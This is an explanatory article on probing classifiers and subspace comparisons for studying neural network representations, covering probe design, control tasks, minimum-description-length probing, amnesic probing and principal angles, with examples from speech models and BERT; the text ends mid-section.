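# Probing classifiers and subspace similarity: what each reveals about neural representations, and at what cost

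## What a probe and a subspace comparison measure

Probing classifiers and subspace comparisons are two methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a recording of speech, into an output, such as a transcript, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. These numbers are the layer's activations. They result from training rather than from anyone's design, and a researcher can't tell by looking at several hundred of them whether they have anything to do with, say, the vowel that the speaker was pronouncing. To find out, the researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the vowel from the activations. Alternatively, the researcher can use a subspace comparison, which computes how closely the directions in which the activations vary coincide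 with some other set of directions, without training a classifier for any task.

### The running example

Wav2vec 2.0 is a much-studied example of a speech model whose layers can be searched for information about sounds and words. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) examines it layer by layer. The model is trained on recordings without transcripts. The training program masks part of each recording, and the model has to pick out the masked content from a set of distractors. Convolutional layers first turn the waveform into a sequence of short frames. Transformer layers, 12 in the Base version and 24 in the Large one, then recompute the numbers for each frame using the rest of the utterance. The Base version produces a frame every 20 milliseconds and has 768 neurons per transformer layer, according to *Orthogonality and isotropy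 of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

People rarely use such a model to fill gaps. Its current uses, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026), include speech recognition and supplying tokens for language models that take speech as input. Practical uses like these are called downstream tasks. A common approach is to freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and train a smaller model for the task on its activations. This requires choosing which layer's activations to use, and the last layer is often a poor choice. In wav2vec 2.0, the upper layers become more like the raw audio features again, so phonetic content peaks in a lower layer. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) found that phonetic content peaks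 nearer the top in HuBERT, a closely related model with a different training target.

Running n frames of speech through the model gives, for each layer, a matrix X of activations with n rows, one per frame, and d columns, one per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses the same layout throughout. An hour of speech gives 180,000 rows. The 12-layer model gives thirteen such matrices, counting the output of the convolutional layers, all with the same frames in the same order. Labels, where there are any, form a separate column of length n, which records the word or phone (a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat") that the speaker was uttering in each frame.

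The word "subspace" means something different depending on whether we read X by rows or by columns. Each row is a frame, represented as a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction in that space is a set of weights on the neurons. Each column is a neuron, represented as a vector of its activations on all n frames. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the columns. It treats a layer as the subspace that its neurons span, meaning the set of all weighted sums of those columns. This makes two models comparable even if one has 768 neurons in a layer and the other 512, because every column has n entries in both. Comparing them by rows would make no sense, since neuron 5 in one model need not correspond to neuron 5 in the other.

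### What each method returns

A probe's score is its accuracy at predicting one property, labelled by the researcher, on held-out examples. Huo and Dunbar's phone probe scores 86% on layer 9 of HuBERT, which means it identifies the correct phone in 86% of test frames using only that layer's activations.

A subspace comparison measures how much two sets of directions overlap, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means that much of the variation in one set also occurs in the other, regardless of what that variation represents.

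*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the probe formally. The original model is f, its activations at layer l for an input x are f_l(x), and the property is z. The probe is a function g that predicts z from f_l(x), and the researcher trains it on a set of pairs (x, z). In the simplest and most common case, g is linear. It multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each class and turns the results into probabilities. With 39 phones and 768 neurons, g has about 30,000 adjustable numbers. The paper points out that the probe's accuracy depends on g and the probing data as well as on f and its training data, so accuracy doesn't measure the layer alone.

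Probe accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the answer from a layer's activations, not how much information they contain in the strict sense. A layer computes its activations from the layer below, so it cannot contain anything about the input that the layer below lacked. Yet in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that probe error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Speech models are more complicated because each row of X covers a single frame. The transformer layers bring in context from the rest of the utterance, as Pasad and colleagues noted in 2021, so a frame's vector can contain more information about the current word than it did in lower layers.

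Researchers had already trained classifiers on word embeddings in 2015 when Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in 2016. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without disturbing it. SVCCA, a method for comparing subspaces, followed in 2017. It first discards the directions along which a layer hardly varies, then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical technique that finds the weighted sums of columns in two matrices that correlate most with each other. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare networks trained from different random starts and to track how layers converge to their final form during training.

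### Three analyses under one name

Researchers use "subspace analysis" for at least three different procedures.

The two matrices in a subspace comparison can come from two layers, two models, or one model before and after further training, but the inputs must be the same. In 2021 Pasad and colleagues compared every transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 with the convolutional output beneath it, and with the same layer after fine-tuning for speech recognition. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) gives two language models the same prompts and compares every layer of one with every layer of the other. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is only loosely a subspace comparison. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) distinguishes CCA, which fits a transformation to find shared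 directions, from CKA, which fits nothing and measures how similarly the inputs are arranged relative to one another.

**Comparing a layer with an outside variable.** Here the second matrix holds data from outside the network, such as spectrogram features, which record the energy at each frequency, or "one-hot" phone labels, with 39 columns that contain a 1 for the current phone and 0 everywhere else. Pasad and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to 11 speech models, using about 7,000 segments each for 39 phones and 500 words. The method is closely related to the linear probe, which also finds weighted sums of neurons that track the labels. Raghu and colleagues had correlated layers with a network's class outputs as well as with other layers, and Alain and Bengio noted early on that this part of the work closely resembled their own.

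**Comparing two subspaces inside one layer.** This analysis uses the rows of X. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) averaged the activations of a 512-neuron layer of a speech model called CPC over all the frames of each phone, then over all the frames of each speaker. This gave 39 phone averages and 40 speaker averages. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages varies most. They then measured how closely each of the top 20 speaker directions aligned with its nearest phone direction, on a scale from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line. The mean was 0.13.

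That result is weak by itself, since the best match among 39 random directions in 512 dimensions would be about 0.11. But activations are far from random. Mohamed and colleagues found that the leading speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained network of the same design, so the separation does seem to come from training. It also makes it possible to remove speaker information with little effect on phone information. When Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions from the activations, the error of a speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while that of a phone probe rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to neighbouring sounds. The direction that marks the current phone as voiced is close to perpendicular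 to the one that marks the previous phone as voiced, so a single frame can encode both facts separately.

The three procedures require different data. Comparing one layer with another requires only recordings. Comparing a layer with phones or words also requires labels, as does finding a speaker subspace and a phone subspace. Comparing a layer with spectrogram features doesn't require labels, because a program computes those features from the audio.

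Papers often describe subspace methods as "lightweight". Pasad and colleagues used the word in 2021 for tools that require no classifier training and no additional labels, which was accurate for their English corpus. But their phone and word analyses still relied on a forced aligner, a program that uses a recording's transcript to mark where each phone and word begins and ends. Those analyses would not be possible for a language with no transcribed speech, however little computing they need.

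### Which questions each can address

The introduction to *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) divides the field by two questions: what one can recover from a representation, and how its geometry changes across layers, models or training. In practice, analysts tend to start with a more specific question.

| Question | Probe | Layer with layer | Layer with outside variable | Two subspaces in one layer |
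|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the property there? | Yes, in a form the probe can read | No | Yes, in linear form | No, it presupposes the property |
| Where is it strongest? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did training change the layer? | Only for the probed property | Yes | Only for that variable | Only for the angle between the two |
| Are two models alike? | Only for the probed property | Yes | Only for that variable | Only for the angle between the two |
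| Do two properties occupy separate directions? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which layer should one use? | A hint | No | A hint | A weak hint |

The "yes" entries for presence depend on the analyst knowing what the label stands for. Linear probes identify words from the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with somewhat over 90% accuracy. Huo and Dunbar objected that a layer could allow this just by encoding phones well, because a word's sounds usually identify it. So they subtracted from each frame the part of its activations that they could predict from its phone, and probed again. Words remained recoverable in the later layers, in many cases even after Huo and Dunbar subtracted the part due to sequences of three phones. The same objection applies to comparing a layer with word labels. Neither method can show that the model uses a property it contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding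 AI from the Inside*, list drawing that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing.

Probes are most naturally used to find where a property is strongest, and the procedure has changed little since 2016. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe on each of the 49 representations in Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in audio directly. The probes identified phones (individual speech sounds) best at layer 11, where they scored 0.646, compared with 0.04 at the input, on a measure that weights rare and common phones equally.

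Probing and subspace comparison reveal different things about how training changed a layer. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed HuBERT at checkpoints throughout its training, which has two stages with different targets. After 250,000 updates, the best layer for phones was layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. Comparing the subspaces of the layers could have shown that the two networks differed, but not that the best layer for phones had changed. It would also detect a change that nobody had thought to label, which a probe for phones could easily miss.

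A speaker probe and a phone probe can both be accurate whether or not the two properties share directions, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they do. Mohamed and colleagues make this complaint about the probing literature generally, arguing that it establishes that classes are separable but reveals little about how the layer arranges them.

Every score in the table is indirect evidence about which layer to use. Mohamed and colleagues found that layers that better separate phone and speaker directions tend to have higher phone-probe accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the transformer models, but probe accuracy is only a stand-in for performance on the downstream task. The task model can also be hard to train. In the 2022 study, layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 had a decent similarity of 0.6 with the phone labels, but the speech recognisers that Pasad and colleagues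 trained on them failed to converge.

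## Training a probe and reading its accuracy

A probing experiment starts with a property and a set of labels for it. In the speech example, the property could be the phone, with labels from a forced aligner. It helps to pick a property that isn't too easy to predict without a neural network. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) predicted the part of speech of English words with 86% accuracy by looking them up in a dictionary built from the probe's training labels. A part-of-speech probe can improve on that baseline by at most 14 percentage points.

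### Preparing the examples

The researcher runs the frozen model over the recordings and saves the activations of every layer. A phone usually lasts several frames, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as one example. Each frame can be its own example. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) instead averages the activations over all the frames of a phone to get one vector per phone. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026), which probes for Mandarin tones, averages over the syllable. The researcher can also average over a whole utterance, but then the probe has to predict which phones occur anywhere in it.

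The next step is to divide the examples into training and test sets. A random division is risky with speech, because activations contain a lot of information about the speaker and the recording. *S-JEPA* (2026) introduces a speech model of the same name and reports that a linear probe on it identifies the speaker with 99.7% accuracy and the audiobook chapter with 93.2% accuracy, even though one person usually reads all the chapters of a book. If the same speaker is in both sets, a phone probe can do well by learning how that person pronounces each vowel, and it will do worse on anyone else.

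Rahul and colleagues avoid this by dividing the speakers into five groups and testing on each group in turn, with a probe trained on the other four. They use the same groups for every layer, so differences between layers can't come from differences in the examples. Speaker identification is the one exception, since a probe can't identify a speaker who wasn't in its training data.

The effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets depends on the property being probed. The 2025 study of phones and tones allowed this overlap, partly because earlier work had found nearly the same phone accuracy with or without it. Overlap is a bigger problem for gender and accent, because each speaker normally has only one of each and a probe can identify the speaker instead. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which probes speech recognisers for both properties, used random splits for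 corpora without speaker records. It says this may have inflated the accuracy of early layers, which could distort its comparison between layers.

### Fitting the classifier

The usual probe is linear, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Given an activation vector x, its probability for class k is:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}$$

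Here w_k is the list of weights for class k and b_k is a constant. Training searches for the weights and constants that minimise this loss over the n training examples, where z_i is the correct label of example i:

$$J(W, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. If the probe assigns equal probability to all 39 phones, this term is log 39, or about 3.7, for every example. If it gives the correct phone a probability of 0.8, the term is about 0.2. The second term, λ times the sum of the squared weights, penalizes large weights. This makes the probe less likely to use its 30,000 or so weights to fit chance patterns in the training set.

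To choose λ, the researcher trains the probe with several values, often spaced by factors of ten, and keeps the one that works best on validation examples held out from training. The test examples play no part in this. Rahul and colleagues skip the search and set the penalty for their classifiers to one divided by the number of training examples. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, avoid iterative training altogether. They put the labels in a matrix Y with a column for each class and a 1 in the correct column of each row, then solve a penalised linear regression directly:

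$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest output. Because this is a formula, the same data always give the same probe.

The researcher then repeats this for each layer and several random seeds, which means thirteen probes per seed for the 12-layer speech model. Even with one seed, an accuracy measured on 10,000 test examples has a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way, according to *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*. A half-point lead over layer 8 isn't much reason to prefer layer 9.

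### Linear probes and more expressive ones

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the common alternative to a linear probe. It has one or more hidden layers between the activations and its output, so it can pick up combinations of activations that no weighted sum captures.

An MLP probe can be useful because nothing in a network's training forces it to arrange information linearly. For example, a linear phone probe scores 82.8% on the speech model S-JEPA and 86.1% on WavLM, an older model. With an MLP probe, S-JEPA gains 5.2 points and WavLM only 1.4, which puts S-JEPA ahead by about half a point. A researcher who ran only linear probes would conclude that S-JEPA has less phonetic information, when much of the difference seems to be in how it stores that information. But the lead is small, and the comparison comes from S-JEPA's own developers.

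The argument against MLP probes is that an MLP can compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. A linear probe is also easier to interpret because it measures the information that linear classifiers can extract from a layer, which is one version of what theorists call usable information.

Linear and MLP probes often give the same best layer. Tanibata and colleagues located phones in HuBERT with an MLP of 256 hidden units, then repeated the experiment without the hidden layer. The best layer was the same for both probes at each of the three checkpoints they compared. Training both takes little compute, and if the results differ, the difference is worth investigating before choosing a layer.

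### What to compare an accuracy with

Accuracy has two advantages over a similarity score. It has a natural unit, the share of examples the probe gets right, and it refers to a named property. But 90% can be excellent or poor, depending on how accurate a trivial method would be.

The simplest trivial method always guesses the most common class. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports two linear probes on BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The probe for named entities (people, places and so on) scores 93.5%, and the one for 12 broad parts of speech scores 92.3%. Always guessing the most common class scores 86.1% on named entities, because most words aren't part of a name, but only 31.8% on parts of speech. So although the two probes have similar accuracy, the named-entity probe removes 53% of the trivial method's errors and the part-of-speech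 probe removes 89%. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) reports this relative error reduction instead of plain accuracy for probes that predict phones (speech sounds).

Balancing the classes makes the score from guessing easy to interpret, but a probe can still make one kind of error more often than another. The Mandarin study trained its probes on equal numbers of syllables with the third and fourth tones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probes reached 82% in the convolutional layers and up to 99% in the higher transformer layers, but in layer 12 they wrongly predicted the third tone four to six times as often as the fourth.

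**An untrained copy of the network** is a more demanding comparison. It has the same design but random weights, so its activations are a scrambled version of the input. Scrambling preserves the information and sometimes makes it easier for a linear probe to read. Chrupała and colleagues trained phone probes on single frames from three speech models and their untrained copies. Training made a clear difference in the transformer, but in the two recurrent models, which process speech one step at a time and carry information forward, probes did nearly as well on the untrained copies as on the trained models. Random recurrent layers mix neighbouring frames and recombine features, and that alone seems to help a linear probe.

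This result changed when Chrupała and colleagues averaged activations over whole utterances instead of probing single frames. The probes then did much better on the trained recurrent models than on the untrained ones, from the first recurrent layer onward. The researchers write that the single-frame probes alone would have led them to conclude that training had little effect on how these models encode phones.

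### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained copy helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the network's design, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate that. The study used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word embeddings, and newspaper text labelled with 45 parts of speech.

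For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Walk" might get tag 17 whether it was a noun or a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, since they didn't exist when it was trained, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. **Selectivity** is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first recurrent layer:

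| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large MLPs gain a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Their extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorisation, and shrinking the hidden layers to 10 units barely lowers their accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way of restraining an MLP, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't help here and slightly lowered the selectivity of the two-layer MLP. Tuning the probe for accuracy on held-out sentences doesn't solve the problem either, because those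 sentences contain mostly the same words, so memorised tags raise accuracy there too.

The extra capacity also changes the kinds of errors the probe makes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined the final -s with the signs of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, but the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

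Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scores 97.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6% on the second, so by accuracy the first layer is slightly better for parts of speech. On the random tags, the same probe scores 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so selectivity is higher for the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 for the first. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word embeddings, which makes the word easier to identify. Knowing the word helps a lot in predicting its part of speech, so the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

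A comparison with an untrained network supports the same conclusion. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points below a probe on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was 20.6, about 11 points below that of the second-layer probe, so it appears to rely much more on recognising words.

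The control score depends on both the probe and the layer, because it measures how easily a given probe can identify words in a given layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probed model was replaced by a randomly initialised one. Hewitt and Liang's control scores also differed between two layers, even though the probe's design was identical.

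Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. They would also work poorly for phones, because giving every phone a random label would mostly just rename the classes, making the control task about as easy as the real one.

The same difficulty affects a more recent result from Li and Subramani, who probed 25 language models, up to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as past tense. As with ELMo, linear probes were more selective than MLPs. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. For the base form it was near zero, even in early layers where accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0. Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations drive the high accuracy. But a word's written form nearly determines its base form and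 fully determines its random label in the control task. A probe that recognises words will do well on both tasks, so we should expect low selectivity even if the model represents base forms well. Anyone who probes a speech model for word identity faces the same issue.

As a simpler control, Rahul and colleagues train a probe on their speech model with shuffled labels. If the labels are shuffled across individual examples, nothing the probe memorises can help with new ones, so its test accuracy should fall to chance. Higher accuracy suggests a leak between the training and test sets. To measure memorisation with these labels, researchers need to use accuracy on the training set, as Pimentel and colleagues do.

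### Charging the probe for what it learns

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives a different answer to the objection that the probe does the learning. It keeps the expressive probe but counts the effort the probe needs as part of the score.

Suppose two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With 39 equally likely phones, each label takes log₂ 39, or about 5.3 bits. If both people have a good probe, the sender can use a shorter code. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is only about 0.3 bits when p is 0.8. The total for all the labels is the cross-entropy used as the training loss, summed over the labels and measured in bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to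 convey it.

The **online code** does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a larger batch, and continue until all n labels are across. If K is the number of classes, B₁ to B_S are the batches and |B₁| is the number of labels in the first batch, the total length is:

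$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_s} \left[ -\log_2 q_{s-1}(z_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

where q with the subscript s−1 is the probe trained on all the batches before batch s. If the property is laid out clearly in the activations, even a probe trained on few examples predicts well, and the total is short. If the probe has to memorise, its early predictions are poor and the total grows. Voita and Titov also used a "variational" code, which includes the cost of the weights explicitly and prunes hidden units that don't earn their keep. The two codes gave similar results, and the online one needs only an ordinary probe trained repeatedly on growing subsets.

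They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's data with the large two-layer MLP. On ELMo's word embeddings, below the recurrent layers, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But with the online code, the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. In the pruned version, the probes kept 33 to 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer for the real tags, compared with 137 to 481 for the random ones. Accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the random tags did not have a shorter code in any of them.

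Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's recurrent layers differently, though. The real tags take 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second, so the first is better by code length, whereas the second had higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's results. A layer's selectivity is higher if word identity is hard to extract from it, even if part of speech is no easier to find. Code length depends only on how easily a probe can learn the real labels, which is closer to what matters in practice to someone who wants a layer to build on.

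Pimentel and colleagues object that a code for the weights requires a prior assumption about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can choose this assumption to favour a preferred probe. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. In their method, *Pareto probing*, the researcher trains many probes on a representation, plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity, and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both, which form a curve. One measure of complexity is how well a probe can fit shuffled training labels. Another, for linear probes, is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size.

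The curves also show why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough. With enough capacity and data, a probe's accuracy depends on what can be inferred from the original sentence, regardless of how the network processed it. By simplicity alone, the best representation is a code that only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, that code and fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. They switched to dependency parsing, which requires finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. On a measure of the area under the curve, BERT then scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. BERT also scored higher in three of the other four languages, but slightly lower in Marathi, at 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

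### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

These controls concern whether a layer contains a property in accessible form, but the model might still not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

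Elazar and colleagues tested for use directly, by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They called this **amnesic probing**. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w, one can remove that direction from an activation vector h:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe will find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what was left until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

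Before any information was removed, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly, a high score because the words were visible in the input. Removing information about the 12 broad parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for random removal, so BERT seems to rely on parts of speech. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, where guessing gets 59.3%, but removing this information left word prediction almost unchanged at 94.2%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than random removal did. The finding that BERT can do without phrase boundaries therefore applies only to visible words. Over all six properties they tested, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six is too few to detect anything but a very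 strong relation.

A bigger worry is how much INLP removes. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and few models would work well after that. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE is a related method that provably removes every linear trace of the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after the property is removed, then after the same number of random directions is removed.

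| Method | 12 parts of speech | 45 parts of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 61.9 / 89.7 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 7.1 / 12.3 |
| INLP, repeated in 2025 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 8.7 / 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 / 94.1 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 79.5 / 94.0 |
| LEACE | 90.2 / 94.0 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |

In the repeated INLP runs, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those runs are useless as evidence. The gentler methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information, but the effect is much smaller. Removing the 12 parts of speech causes a drop of 4 to 7 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues measured. Nobody in this exchange rechecked phrase boundaries, the best-known example of information that is present but unused, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't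 have the data.

Barez and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that a probe on its own supports no causal claim. They consider high accuracy good evidence that a layer encodes a property, and they find probes suitable for comparing layers, checking for sensitive information and suggesting hypotheses. Showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention. One option is to remove the information from the activations, although the model's performance may not change if it holds a second copy elsewhere. Another is activation patching, which takes the part of the activations that the probe reads on one input and copies it into the model's processing of a different input. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses that part. They also warn that low accuracy does not prove a property is absent.

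This objection matters less for the running example than for research into how models work. Someone choosing a layer of wav2vec 2.0 for a speech recogniser will train a new model on the frozen activations, and that model can use phonetic information whether or not wav2vec 2.0 does.

### Signs of a failed probe

Accuracy may understate the effect of training when a probe scores nearly as well on an untrained copy of the network. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probes got 97.8% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings. The gap was only about two points, but the online code took 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. Training the probe on less data can also expose the difference. Hewitt and Liang cite work by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained networks had almost the same accuracy with the probe's full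 training set. When the researchers cut that set, the trained networks did clearly better.

Accuracy can also vary as much between seeds as between layers. With one seed, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 97.31% on the second. With another seed, the order flipped, with scores of 97.38% and 97.48%. Anyone who ran only one seed would have had no real basis for naming a best layer. The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

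The most serious sign is a sharp drop in accuracy on new data, which also happens when probes for deception in language models are tested on new kinds of deception. In speech, a large drop on new speakers means the probe was relying on familiar voices, while a drop on a different corpus may mean it had learned features of the microphone or the room. A good average can also obscure poor accuracy on rare cases. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the probes did well on common words and inflections, but rare ones accounted for most of the errors, so it is worth checking the rare phones separately before choosing a layer.

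## Computing a subspace comparison

A subspace comparison uses a few standard matrix operations to measure the angles between two sets of directions, then combines the angles into a score. Methods differ mainly in how they combine the angles.

### Principal angles

Two lines through the same point form a single angle, but comparing two planes, or two subspaces with hundreds of dimensions, requires a list of angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, but only among directions perpendicular to those already used in the same subspace, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The mathematician Camille Jordan introduced these angles in 1875, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019).

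In practice no search is necessary. An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of directions that span it, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of one subspace and the columns of V are an orthonormal basis of the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of a small matrix:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U^\top V)$$

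Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular axes, and numerical libraries can compute them. The standard procedure comes from *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973). It builds the two bases with a QR factorisation, which turns any set of columns into perpendicular ones, and then takes the singular values. Björck and Golub also compute the sines of the angles, which makes very small angles more accurate because the cosine hardly changes when the angle is near zero.

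Take two planes in three dimensions. The first contains the x and y axes. The second contains the x axis and a direction tilted 60 degrees away from the y axis, towards the z axis. Then:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U^\top V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The mean squared overlap is (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share, here one. Any two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share a line. In general, subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions inside an n-dimensional space share at least k₁ + k₂ − n dimensions. This forced overlap becomes a problem when a layer has many neurons and the researcher has few recordings.

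The angles depend only on the subspaces and not on the bases. Suppose we rotate the two basis directions of the second plane by 45 degrees within that plane. The product becomes

$$U^\top V' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.35 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its singular values are still 1 and 0.5. But no single entry is larger than 0.71, so anyone who compared the basis directions pair by pair would miss the fact that the planes share a line.

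### Activation space and sample space

The formula works only if U and V have the same number of rows and each row stands for the same thing in both. This depends on whether we read X by rows or by columns.

Reading by rows gives directions in activation space, with one entry per neuron, so both subspaces must come from the same layer of the same model. Comparing a subspace from wav2vec 2.0 with one from HuBERT would run without an error, since both models have 768 neurons per layer, but the result would be meaningless. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) proves that principal angles stay the same when the same rotation applies to both subspaces. Rotating only one changes the angles, and nothing in training gives two separate models the same orientation.

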